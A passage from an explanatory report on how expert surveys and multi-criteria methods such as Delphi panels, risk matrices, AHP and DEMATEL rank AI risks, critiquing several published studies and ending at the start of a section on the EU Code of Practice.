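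An AI summary can introduce a different bias. Everyone who reads it gets the same selection, so a misleading summary can shift many people in the same direction, whereas one panellist's misreading affects only one set of answers. The sample summary opens with the concerned experts and doesn't mention those who doubt that AI has real goals until near the end. It also shows every reader one expert's prediction that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own.

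The researchers say they reviewed and verified all the AI-generated content, which should have caught invented claims. Checking whether the summaries were balanced is harder. Independent readers who don't know the panel's scores could rate how alarming each summary is and how alarming the comments beneath it are. If the summaries were consistently more alarming than the comments, and the panel's later answers moved in that direction, the summaries would be a likely cause.

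Panellists may also have mistaken summaries for individual experts' comments. One panellist objected to "two other experts' comments", but the second began "Experts raise fundamental questions about how to judge harm", which sounds much more like a line from a summary than an expert's own comment.

Pre-filled answers probably reduced convergence. A busy expert could leave an old answer in place without reconsidering it, and the data would look the same as if they had weighed every argument and decided not to change it. Page timings, if the survey software recorded them, would help to tell these cases apart, as would new comments beside unchanged scores. Pre-filling also had a practical benefit, since a panellist facing 24 risks, seven actors and 14 sectors might otherwise have given up.

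These effects could cancel out, so the spread of the final answers can't show whether feedback had much influence. Saeri and colleagues say items that met their consensus threshold reflect "genuine agreement", but the threshold shows only that the final ratings were close. The ratings might have been just as close in the first round, or might have converged because of a good argument, a tall bar on a chart or a biased summary.

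Some evidence suggests that the panel didn't simply conform. Experts still disagreed sharply at the end about the chance of catastrophe, and several used their comments to argue with the feedback. One was surprised that more people didn't consider the arts and recreation sector highly vulnerable to toxic content, and cited a news report about Meta's chatbots. Another dismissed as hand-waving the argument that bias comes from developers' choices of data and training. But the researchers selected the published comments partly for their clarity and distinctness, so we can't tell from them how common such resistance was.

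It is unclear how much feedback the experts received on severity. The main text describes feedback in the second and third rounds. The supplement's captions list feedback in both rounds for vulnerability, but only in the third for severity. If the captions are right, the experts had one chance to revise their severity ratings after seeing other people's answers, which would limit both learning and conformity.

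Saeri and colleagues report no comparison between rounds in the paper, but they say that all their data are public. If the files link each person's answers across the three rounds, an analyst could calculate how answers changed among the 214 people who finished, so that dropouts don't distort the comparison.

### Guarding against false agreement

Organisers should collect every expert's first answer before that person sees anyone else's. The 272-expert study did this. A real-time Delphi like the Millennium Project's guarantees this only if the organisers hide other people's contributions until a participant has submitted their own ratings.

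Organisers can have panellists read the arguments for a high and a low rating and revise their answers before seeing the histogram. Bolger and Wright also want organisers to collect fuller reasoning and feed it back, so that panellists have something better to follow than confidence or the majority. This would add a step and a lot of reading, and it wouldn't remove anchoring entirely, because many arguments contain numbers.

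Good reasons don't guarantee good answers, either. Bolger and colleagues cite research in which people were much more willing to accept advice when advisers gave reasons, and written reasons were more persuasive than spoken ones. A well-written argument for a wrong answer would presumably be persuasive too. Asking panellists which new fact or argument changed their mind would at least identify those who changed it without one.

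With a panel of more than 200, organisers could test the feedback while using it. They could randomly give some experts an AI summary and others only the comments, put the sceptical arguments first for half the readers, and leave some forms blank. A small group could answer again without feedback. If that group converged as much as the rest, experts reconsidering their own answers would explain the agreement better than the influence of other people's opinions.

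The easiest remedy is to publish the first-round results. For each risk, organisers can show the average, the spread and the rank before and after feedback for the people who answered both times. If the top five risks were the same in both rounds, feedback didn't change which risks came out on top, even if it changed their scores. If a risk rose from tenth place to third, readers would want to see the argument that changed the panellists' ratings, and should be wary of the new rank if the organisers can't find one.

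## What happens to risks that only a few experts raise?

Feedback can push experts to give up an unusual answer, but a hazard can also disappear from a study without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that only two of the 40 people on a panel know about a fault in the AI software that several water companies use to dose chlorine. The organisers' routine decisions could remove this hazard from the study at four points, even if no one argues that it is harmless.

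### Four ways to lose a hazard

A fault that engineers noticed last month may be missing from the seed list, because organisers usually compile these lists from published work. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), organisers most commonly structure the first round in advance because this makes the procedure simpler for them and the panellists. Linstone and Turoff say that one common cause of failure in Delphi studies is specifying the questions so tightly that panellists can't contribute other perspectives.

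Letting panellists add items only partly solves the problem. Turoff, in his advice on fitting a study into three rounds, concedes that these items won't be examined as fully as the organisers' own topics. If two experts add a risk in the first round, the other panellists first rate it in the second and can reconsider only once, in the third.

The organisers may also merge the fault into a broader category. On the list used in the 272-expert study, it would probably belong under "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably in any setting. Saeri and colleagues report that 127 panellists said they knew about this category. Two people might mention the fault in their comments, but the category's score would mostly reflect the failures everyone else had in mind, such as bad medical or financial advice.

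After an open first round, organisers can shorten the list by dropping items that too few people named. The 2019 answers collected by Stahl and colleagues show how much the cut-off matters. With 41 usable answers, a 10 per cent minimum would have required five mentions. That would have kept concentration of power, which had exactly five, but dropped job losses, which had three, even though the panel later rated job losses the issue most likely to attract attention.

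Luck also affects whether a little-known hazard passes such a test. If 2 per cent of the specialists in a field know about it, a random panel of 40 has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one of them, a 19 per cent chance of at least two and a 5 per cent chance of at least three. A minimum of three mentions would therefore eliminate the hazard about 19 times out of 20, however dangerous it is.

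If the fault gets as far as the ratings, it can still vanish in the average. Say the two experts who know about it rate it 5 and the other 38 rate it 1. The mean is (2 × 5 + 38 × 1) / 40, or 1.2, which probably puts it last. A trivial nuisance could get the same result:

| Hazard | Ratings | Mean | Median | Middle half of the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine fault | Two 5s and 38 1s | 1.2 | 1 | All 1 |
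| Trivial nuisance | Eight 2s and 32 1s | 1.2 | 1 | All 1 |

Organisers usually send the median and interquartile range back to the panel, but these don't distinguish the two hazards either. If the organisers applied the 272-expert study's consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility, they would report agreement that the fault hardly matters, because 95 per cent of the ratings equal the median.

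The 38 experts who gave low ratings may have looked into the risk and judged it harmless, or they may never have heard of it. A "don't know" option separates the two groups. If all 38 chose it, the mean would be 5. Saeri and colleagues offered this option for vulnerability and responsibility, and asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about. But they also required at least ten ratings before treating a result as stable. All 24 of their risks met this requirement, but a hazard known to only two people would not. The requirement is sensible, since one careless answer can ruin an average of two. However, it means that discarding uninformed ratings could leave such a hazard out of the ranking instead of at the bottom.

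The two experts' reasons would be more useful than their scores, but *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* notes that panellists often give only a single figure, without justifying extreme estimates in writing, particularly in laboratory studies.

### What "weapons and cyberattacks" conceals

"Weapons and cyberattacks" was the most common top concern among the 272 experts. The category includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals who misuse off-the-shelf AI tools.

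The panel gave the whole category a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe, but nobody can tell how much each risk in it contributed to that figure. The experts might have been thinking mostly of engineered pathogens and hardly at all of malware, or the reverse. A government would need better disease surveillance in the first case and more secure software in the second. If four of the 84 experts who claimed to know about the category based their ratings on radiological weapons, the score wouldn't show that either.

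One panellist's top concerns were AI-enabled cyberweapons, the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats, and the neglect of AI systems' welfare. The first two both fit under "weapons and cyberattacks", so someone who considered them separate priorities could not select each by name. The researchers published this comment under "dangerous capabilities" and "AI welfare", so the panellist may have used "dangerous capabilities", which overlaps with weapons, to register one of the first two concerns.

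Splitting the category would have lengthened an already long survey. A full set of answers on one risk consisted of 30 judgements: two estimates of severity, seven ratings of actors' vulnerability, seven of their responsibility and 14 of sectors' vulnerability. Replacing one category with four would have added 90 judgements for anyone who rated all four. The researchers say that a finer division would have been too demanding for a three-round study.

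An easier solution is to keep the broad category and ask each expert which threat they mainly had in mind. The researchers suggest that later studies look inside the highest-priority categories. This would help with weapons, but it would miss a serious hazard inside a low-ranked category.

### The AI welfare item

A risk can be on the list and still not get a meaningful score, as happened with AI welfare. This item covered the treatment and possible rights of AI systems that might be sentient (able to feel). Forty-eight of the 272 experts claimed to know about it, fewer than for any other risk except environmental harm.

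The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which included harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adapt it where appropriate. The experts found this difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of how much the risk mattered. The vulnerability questions had a similar gap, because all seven types of actor were human roles or institutions. Experts also disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm to AI systems or for harm to people.

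The published comments show that the experts read the item differently. One expert divided it into two questions: how likely people are to mistreat AI systems if those systems have welfare, and how likely they are to make harmful decisions if they wrongly believe AI systems have welfare. This expert thought current systems very probably had no welfare, but expected the mistaken belief to cause some harm. A low severity rating from someone who answered only the first question would not contradict a high rating from someone who answered the second.

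Another expert was more than 99.999 per cent sure that the risk was nothing, but thought that in the remaining "0.0001%" case people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. The severity scale could hardly record this view. If experts used whole points, the lowest probability they could give "catastrophic" was 1 per cent, 10,000 times the chance this expert had in mind. The top level also started at a million deaths, so the scale could not distinguish that from something vastly worse.

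Other experts must have given much higher figures. The researchers report that all 24 risks had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so the average for AI welfare must have been at least 5 per cent. That average seems to combine estimates from people who considered the danger almost impossible and people who took it seriously, and the two groups may have been answering different questions.

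The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility and put the results in the supplement. They warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Leaving it out of the charts was better than printing a misleading rank, but they still counted it in their totals. Without it, the finding that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would become either 17 or 18 of 23. They also say the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. Animals had no item of their own, so readers could not spot the gap from an odd score.

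Asking the expert's two questions separately would have made the answers easier to interpret. Organisers would still need a way to compare harm to AI systems with harm to people, and specialists who disagree about whether AI systems can suffer are unlikely to agree on a method.

### Methods that keep minority views

In Turoff's policy Delphi, which seeks out opposing views, panellists can always answer "no judgment", so they needn't give a low score to something they know nothing about. They also rate an argument's importance separately from their confidence that it is true. After the vote, the organisers point out items on which opinion is polarised or spread across the whole scale, and items that very few people felt able to judge, and ask for more comments on them. They would do this for the chlorine fault if the other 38 panellists answered "no judgment".

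Even a policy Delphi can drop the fault, though. Early on, the organisers identify unimportant issues that they can discard, and they might include the fault because of its 38 low ratings.

Other kinds of Delphi study also aim for something other than agreement. PH Schwäbisch Gmünd's *Delphi variants* describes the argumentative Delphi, which concentrates on the reasons behind experts' ratings. Steinert's *A dissensus based online Delphi approach* (2009) presents a version based on disagreement for exploratory research. Exploration suits a panel that is looking for hazards, but ranking them eventually requires putting some below others.

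An ordinary Delphi study may also preserve more disagreement than a committee does. Nancy Goldstein compared a Delphi study of steel and ferroalloys with a conventional panel study run at the same time. Linstone and Turoff report that the forecasts largely agreed, but the conventional panel presented a single definitive view, while the Delphi study showed where its members were uncertain or disagreed. This is only one comparison, on a subject far from AI.

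Organisers can invite dissenters to write a minority report and publish it beside the ranking. The dissenters could describe the risk, give their evidence and explain what would change their minds. However, a report from only a few people may reveal who they are. Readers may also give it too much weight if it gets as much space as the majority's view, though stating how many experts support each view would help.

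Organisers can also assign a panellist to argue for a hazard that few others take seriously. The advocate can gather evidence without staking their reputation on the conclusion, since everyone knows the role was assigned. But an advocate who doesn't believe the case may argue it badly, and a skilled one may make a weak case look strong. Turoff has a similar concern about organisers, who he says may add comments to draw attention to neglected issues but should do so sparingly and not steer the panel towards one answer.

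Publishing the number of experts who gave each rating requires the least extra work. Readers would see two ratings of 5 and 38 ratings of 1 instead of a mean of 1.2. When experts spread points over several levels, as in the 272-expert study, organisers also need to publish the individual answers, because a chart of average distributions would again hide the views of a few experts.

Published comments can lose minority views too. Saeri and colleagues chose three to five excerpts for each risk, selecting them partly because they reflected a pattern across several experts. This shows readers the panel's typical reasoning, but an argument that only one person made is less likely to be chosen. The researchers also looked for distinct reasoning, which may have led them to include some unusual arguments. Reserving one excerpt per risk for a serious argument that nobody else made would include minority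 views more reliably.

### How often are isolated warnings right?

Most isolated suggestions may be mistaken, and keeping them all could make a ranking useless. If each of 40 panellists added one unusual hazard to a list of 24, the list would grow to 64. If checking a suggestion took one day and one in 50 turned out to be a real danger, finding each real danger would take 50 days on average. That would be worth the time if the danger could poison a city's water, but not if it could only cause a few billing errors.

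Acting on a false warning can also do harm. The expert who split the AI welfare item into two questions worried that people who wrongly believe AI systems can suffer may make bad decisions to protect them. The case for listening to the two panellists who raised the chlorine fault is strong only because the other 38 don't know the subject. If those 38 had examined the fault and found it harmless, their agreement would be good evidence against the two.

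None of the AI panels reports what later happened to hazards that only one or two members raised, so they can't show how often such warnings prove right. The experiment by Bolger and colleagues can't show this either, because the researchers chose the opposing answers so that every participant was in the minority.

Judging dissenters only by famous disasters would make them look far more reliable than they are. People remember the Challenger explosion and look for those who warned against the launch, but few remember an objection to a launch that went well.

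A fair test of these warnings would record every hazard that only one or two panellists raised, the harm they expected, and the date by which they expected it. Researchers would later check how many of the warnings came true and compare the result with that for hazards most of the panel had named. They would also have to look for warnings that someone acted on, because a hazard that an engineer fixed in time would otherwise count as a false alarm.

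Organisers can keep little-known hazards on a separate list and assign someone to check each one before the panel ranks it. A few calls to engineers at the water companies might settle the question of the chlorine fault faster than another round of ratings.

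## How are several criteria combined into one ranking?

Organisers still have to rank the risks on the final list. A risk that scores highest on severity may score lowest on likelihood, and different multi-criteria methods (rules for combining the scores) can rank the same risks differently.

In an invented example, a panel has scored three risks from 1 to 9, with 9 the worst:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Irreversibility | Difficulty of detection |
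| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons misuse | 9 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Discrimination | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Fraud | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

### Matrices and products

A risk matrix is a table with levels of severity along one side and levels of likelihood along the other. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high, and organisers look up each risk's cell. Suppose scores of 1 to 3 count as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as high. Discrimination and fraud both have medium severity and high likelihood, so they share a cell, which most organisers would give high priority. Weapons misuse has high severity and low likelihood, so it would get medium priority in a matrix that treats the two criteria alike.

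Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to companies trying to build human-level AI, because the matrices are easy to use and to explain to managers. They suggest these companies could give severity more weight than likelihood, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe well. Another option is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, which depends mainly on how good the existing safeguards are. They also warn that splitting a risk into parts can lower its priority, because each part is less likely than the whole.

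Engineers often multiply the scores instead. In failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure for working through the ways in which a product or process can fail, they calculate a risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Occurrence means likelihood, and a high detectability score means the problem is hard to notice before it does harm. Multiplying the scores for weapons misuse gives 9 × 2 × 8 = 144, while discrimination gets 336 and fraud gets 180. Koessler and Schuett cite two groups of researchers who have adapted this analysis to AI.

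The formula counts all three criteria equally, so a frequent but minor risk can get the same score as a rare but severe one. For example, if two risks are equally hard to detect, one with a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 9 scores the same as one with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 2.

### Weights from paired comparisons

A weighted sum lets organisers decide how much each criterion counts. They multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add the results:

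total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for severity, likelihood and irreversibility, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. (The example leaves detection out from here on.)

Few people can say offhand whether severity deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.6. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks them to compare two criteria at a time. A 1 means that both are equally important and a 9 means that one is extremely more important than the other. Suppose an expert gives severity a 3 over likelihood and a 5 over irreversibility, and gives likelihood a 3 over irreversibility. The opposite comparisons are the reciprocals:

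| | Severity | Likelihood | Irreversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

With three criteria, analysts can multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.466, 1 and 0.405. Dividing each by their sum, 3.872, gives weights of 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105. With more criteria, analysts usually find the weights by solving Aw = λw, where A is the table, w is the list of weights and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue.

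The expert's answers don't quite fit together. If severity is three times as important as likelihood, and likelihood three times as important as irreversibility, severity should be nine times as important as irreversibility, not five. AHP measures such mismatches with a consistency index:

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

For n = 3 criteria, fully consistent answers give a λ of 3. The answers here give 3.039, so the consistency index is about 0.019. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for three-by-three tables filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.03. Analysts usually accept a ratio of up to 0.1.

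A low ratio shows only that the expert's answers are consistent with one another. Someone who swapped severity and likelihood in every comparison would get the same ratio.

AHP takes many comparisons because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten criteria need 45 comparisons, and comparing all 24 risks from the 272-expert study in pairs would take 276 for each criterion. The best-worst method needs only 17 comparisons for ten criteria. The expert picks the most and least important criteria, compares the most important with each of the others, and compares each of the others with the least important. A computer then looks for the weights whose ratios are closest to the expert's answers. With three criteria, the method uses the same three comparisons as AHP, and here it gives weights of about 0.625, 0.264 and 0.111.

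### How much do the weights matter?

The table below shows the three risks under each method. In the last row, the weights for severity and likelihood have changed places.

| Method | Weapons misuse | Discrimination | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk matrix | Medium | High | High |
| Risk priority number | 144 | 336 | 180 |
| Weighted sum, severity 0.637 and likelihood 0.258 | 7.19 | 6.41 | 5.82 |
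| Weighted sum, severity 0.258 and likelihood 0.637 | 4.54 | 7.17 | 7.34 |

Swapping the two weights reverses the order, even though the experts' scores stay the same. A modest change in the weights can also alter the ranking. If irreversibility keeps its weight of 0.105, weapons misuse ranks first only when the weight on severity is above 0.55. Discrimination ranks first when that weight is between about 0.34 and 0.55, and fraud ranks first when it is lower.

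A sensitivity test measures how far the weights can change before the ranking changes. The result depends on how the weight taken from one criterion is redistributed. Suppose the organisers cut the weight of severity by a fifth, to 0.51. If they divide the removed weight between the other two criteria in proportion to their existing weights, weapons misuse and discrimination tie at 6.56. If they give it all to likelihood, weapons misuse falls to last place, with 6.30.

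Averaging the weights of a divided panel can also put first a risk that no expert's weights put first. Suppose half the experts hold the first set of weights and half hold the swapped set. Analysts usually combine paired comparisons with a geometric mean, and the geometric mean of 3 and 1/3 is 1, so the panel appears to consider severity and likelihood equally important. Discrimination then ranks first with 6.77, ahead of fraud with 6.54 and weapons misuse with 5.90, although half the experts' weights put weapons misuse first and the other half's put fraud first. Discrimination may be a sensible compromise, but officials should know that it is a compromise. This problem arises even when all experts have an equal say, so it is separate from the question of how much each group should count.

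### Does the arithmetic mean anything?

Most of these scores are ordinal, meaning that a higher score is worse but by no defined amount. A risk scored 8 for likelihood is not necessarily four times as likely as one scored 2, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

Suppose each extra point of severity means ten times as much harm, and each extra point of likelihood means twice the probability. Weapons misuse scores three points higher than discrimination on severity and six points lower on likelihood, so its expected harm is 1,000 / 64, or about 16 times as large. Multiplying the two scores instead ranks discrimination higher, with 48 against 18 for weapons misuse.

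One remedy is to define each score by a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability, as Saeri and colleagues partly did with their severity scale. If each extra point on either scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, organisers should add the severity and likelihood scores, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. When one risk is worse than another on every criterion, simple scores are a reasonable way to get a rough order, which their defenders can argue is often all an organisation needs, though a formula is rarely necessary in that case.

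A weighted sum that includes likelihood as a criterion can also give a high rank to a risk the panel considers impossible. If the panel lowered the likelihood score for weapons misuse to 0, the risk's total would still be 6.68, and it would still rank first. Organisers can avoid this by using the weighted sum only to combine different kinds of harm, such as deaths and lost rights, and then multiplying the result by the risk's probability.

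Risk matrices can also rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, as Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

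A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and risk is frequency times severity. The matrix rates a hazard medium if only one of its two values is high, and low if neither is. Suppose also that every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and a risk of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low. Under these assumptions, every medium-rated hazard has a lower risk than every low-rated one.

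AI risks may well follow this pattern. The three in the example do, since the more severe risks are also the less likely.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as the argument requires. The matrix still sorted the real infections correctly into low and medium risks, although the low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They found a clear error only after adding invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of at least 3 was rated low.

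Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep risk matrices but use them only to inform decisions. A matrix can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong. Their test was small and had to use invented data to show the error, so it can't show how often real matrices mislead.

Even a perfect ranking would not be enough to decide how an organisation should spend its money. Cox points out that priority categories are a poor basis for allocating resources. If a cheap measure would prevent most fraud and no known measure would do much about weapons misuse, it may be best to pay for the fraud measure first, even if fraud ranks lower.

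### When a new risk changes the order of the others

In its original form, AHP also compares the risks in pairs, then rescales the results so that the risks' shares add up to 1 on each criterion. Adding a risk therefore changes the other risks' shares and can change their order.

Converting the scores in the example to shares gives weapons misuse 0.369, discrimination 0.331 and fraud 0.300. Suppose the organisers then add two more possible disasters, each scoring 9 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 9 for irreversibility. Weapons misuse no longer leads alone on severity, while discrimination and fraud remain far ahead on likelihood. Among the original three, discrimination now leads with 0.214, followed by fraud with 0.203 and weapons misuse with 0.202.

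Organisers can prevent these reversals by scoring every risk against a fixed scale. The total for weapons misuse then stays at 7.19, however many risks they add. Some defenders of AHP think reversals can be reasonable, because an option may be worth less when there are others like it. This makes some sense for a car buyer, who may value a car that stands out, but little sense for risks, because a second possible disaster doesn't make the first any less harmful.

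### Uncertain scores and linked risks

Fuzzy scoring replaces each score with a range. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) defines a triangular fuzzy number by its lowest, middle and highest values. An expert who calls the likelihood of weapons misuse "low" might mean (1, 2, 3). If every score in the example can be one point higher or lower, without going above 9, the total for weapons misuse lies between 6.19 and 7.45 and that for discrimination between 5.41 and 7.41. The ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. However, analysts usually turn each range back into a single number to rank the risks, which hides the overlap. The ranges also depend on somebody's decision about what "low" means.

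All the methods so far score each risk as if the others did not exist. DEMATEL, short for Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, instead maps how risks influence one another. *Blockchain Technology Adoption in Food Bank Supply Chains* (2025) gives this as its main advantage over AHP and failure mode and effects analysis. Experts rate how strongly each risk influences every other one, often from 0 (no influence) to 4 (very high influence). Analysts put the average ratings in a table, X, and carry out two steps:

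N = X / (the largest row total in X)

T = N(I − N)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second formula equals N + N² + N³ and so on, so it adds up direct influence and influence along every indirect path. If biased data has an influence of 0.5 on biased output, and biased output has an influence of 0.4 on unfair hiring, this path adds 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, to the total influence of biased data on unfair hiring.

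For each risk, D is the sum of its row in T and measures the influence it exerts, while R is the sum of its column and measures the influence it receives. Analysts call D + R the risk's prominence. They class the risk as a cause if D − R is positive and as an effect if it is negative.

A risk can be prominent in DEMATEL without being harmful in itself. Lack of transparency, for example, might influence nearly every other risk on a list but do little direct damage. DEMATEL is therefore better for finding risks worth tackling because of their effects on other risks than for ranking risks by severity. Its arrows also represent experts' untested beliefs about what causes what.

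### Two recent studies of AI

*Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* (Venugopal, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used both AHP and DEMATEL. A panel of five healthcare practitioners, six AI researchers and data scientists, and four policy and regulatory experts judged 15 obstacles to using AI to predict patients' health risks. Some of these obstacles, such as bias, are AI risks, while others, such as cost, are ordinary business problems. The researchers sorted the obstacles into five groups of three, which reduced the paired comparisons from 105 to 25.

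| Obstacle | AHP weight | AHP rank | DEMATEL prominence rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data privacy and protection | 0.142 | 1st | 1st |
| Data quality and completeness | 0.136 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Algorithmic bias and fairness | 0.122 | 3rd | 5th |
| Transparency of algorithms | 0.106 | 4th | 13th |
| Lack of AI governance | 0.085 | 7th | 3rd |
| Systems that can't exchange data | 0.048 | 13th | 4th |

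The two methods put the same two obstacles first, but their rankings then differ. Experts gave little weight to the problem of systems that can't exchange data, but thought it was closely linked to other problems. A hospital that used only the AHP ranking might leave this obstacle until almost last, while one that used only DEMATEL might start on it early.

The researchers tested the AHP ranking by raising and lowering the weights of the five groups by 10 and 20 per cent. They report that privacy and data quality remained dominant every time, which is hard to reconcile with the published weights. Both obstacles belong to the data group, so cutting that group's weight by 20 per cent would reduce privacy to 0.114 and data quality to 0.109. Algorithmic bias, in another group, would still have at least 0.122 and would move into first place. The test also could not have changed the order of privacy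 and data quality, because changing their group's weight scales both equally.

The figures contain other errors. The 15 AHP weights should add up to 1 but add up to 1.22. The D − R values should add up to zero, since any influence one obstacle exerts is influence another receives, but they add up to 0.89. These gaps are too large to come from rounding. The order may still be right, but readers can't check it from the published results.

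*Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025) covers 14 risks of generative AI. Fifteen developers, 15 users and 15 policymakers rated how strongly each risk influenced the others. The researchers used grey DEMATEL, which first turns each verbal rating into a range, much as fuzzy scoring does. There were no separate criteria such as severity, so there were no weights to test. They could have tested how the results changed with different ratings, but their methods and findings include no such test.

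They report that toxic output and improper use ranked high in all three groups, and that toxic output had the most influence in the developers' answers. But if we add up each row in the table of developers' answers, toxic output comes seventh, with 2.12. Adversarial prompts, which people write to trick a system into harmful behaviour, come first with 3.03. Toxic output does come first in the users' table.

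Jonnala and colleagues name "regulatory non-compliance" as one of the policymakers' three most pressing risks, but their list of risks uses the same code for copyright infringement. In the policymakers' table, that risk has the lowest prominence of all 14. Organisations should recalculate the ranking from the tables before using either study.

Overlapping criteria can distort a weighted ranking by counting the same error twice. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns weights to criteria for judging health chatbots. Factually incorrect information has a weight of 0.089, and hallucination, in which a system makes things up, has a weight of 0.070. A chatbot that invents a drug dose could lose points under both. Their combined weight is about 0.16, more than the 0.11 for the entire user experience category.

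### Discussing risks before calculating

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University that combines calculation with discussion. Specialists first define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as the number of deaths or how well people can control their exposure. They then summarize each risk in a standard format. Members of the public or other groups use these summaries to rank the risks.

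In a typical session, participants read the summaries and rank the risks directly. They then say how important each attribute is, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from those answers. Participants compare the two rankings and think about why they differ. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on an order. Finally, everyone ranks the risks again alone, which lets people depart from the group's view.

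The comparison is useful because either ranking could be wrong. Suppose someone ranks discrimination first, but the ranking calculated from their weights puts weapons misuse first. They may have given severity more weight than they think it deserves. Or they may care about something the criteria leave out, such as the fact that discrimination is already happening. An ordinary weighted sum would have produced only the calculated ranking, so nobody would have noticed the conflict.

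Florig and colleagues created a test case with 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tried it on 218 risk managers in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001). The direct and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups, and participants were satisfied with the process. People often ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Agreement was weaker for a set of risks that the researchers called high-variance.

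These results are encouraging, but they show only that the rankings are consistent, not that they are accurate. The direct and calculated rankings could agree because both rely on the same misleading summary. School risks are also easier to assess than AI risks because there are records of bus crashes and sports injuries. For a risk such as loss of control over AI systems, whoever writes the summary would have to choose between very different estimates or print them all.

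The method has some support outside the school. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared the method's rankings of homeland-security risks with those from a nationally representative US survey, and found that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to discussion, because the method also gives people information to read.

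The US Department of Homeland Security considered the method when it had to compare cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the department reached a consensus on which threats stood out. According to its abstract, there was too little time for AHP, and a rank order alone would not have shown how large the risks were.

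## How did negotiation fix the official lists of AI risks?

Governments and regulators also publish lists of AI risks that companies are expected to act on, and they often settle these lists by negotiation. Unlike experts in a survey, who answer for themselves, many participants in a negotiation speak for an employer, an industry or a cause. Participants also know that the result may cost them money. A few drafters decide which comments change the text, whereas survey organisers count the answers.

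The public drafts of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI show how negotiation shaped an official list of risks. The main list shrank from six risks in the first draft of November 2024 to four in the final text of July 2025.

### What the law means by systemic risk

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act doesn't make clear what its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks means in practice, and the Code is meant to explain it. The duty currently applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), such as GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

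Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
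- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that makes a model to the firms that build products on it and their customers.

The definition determines which risks count but doesn't rank them by severity. Most of the later argument was about the word "specific". A bank's credit-scoring software can discriminate without advanced AI, so discrimination is not specific to the most capable models on a strict reading. It can be on a looser reading, because one advanced model used in thousands of products could spread the same bias further than any single bank's software.

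### Who held the pen

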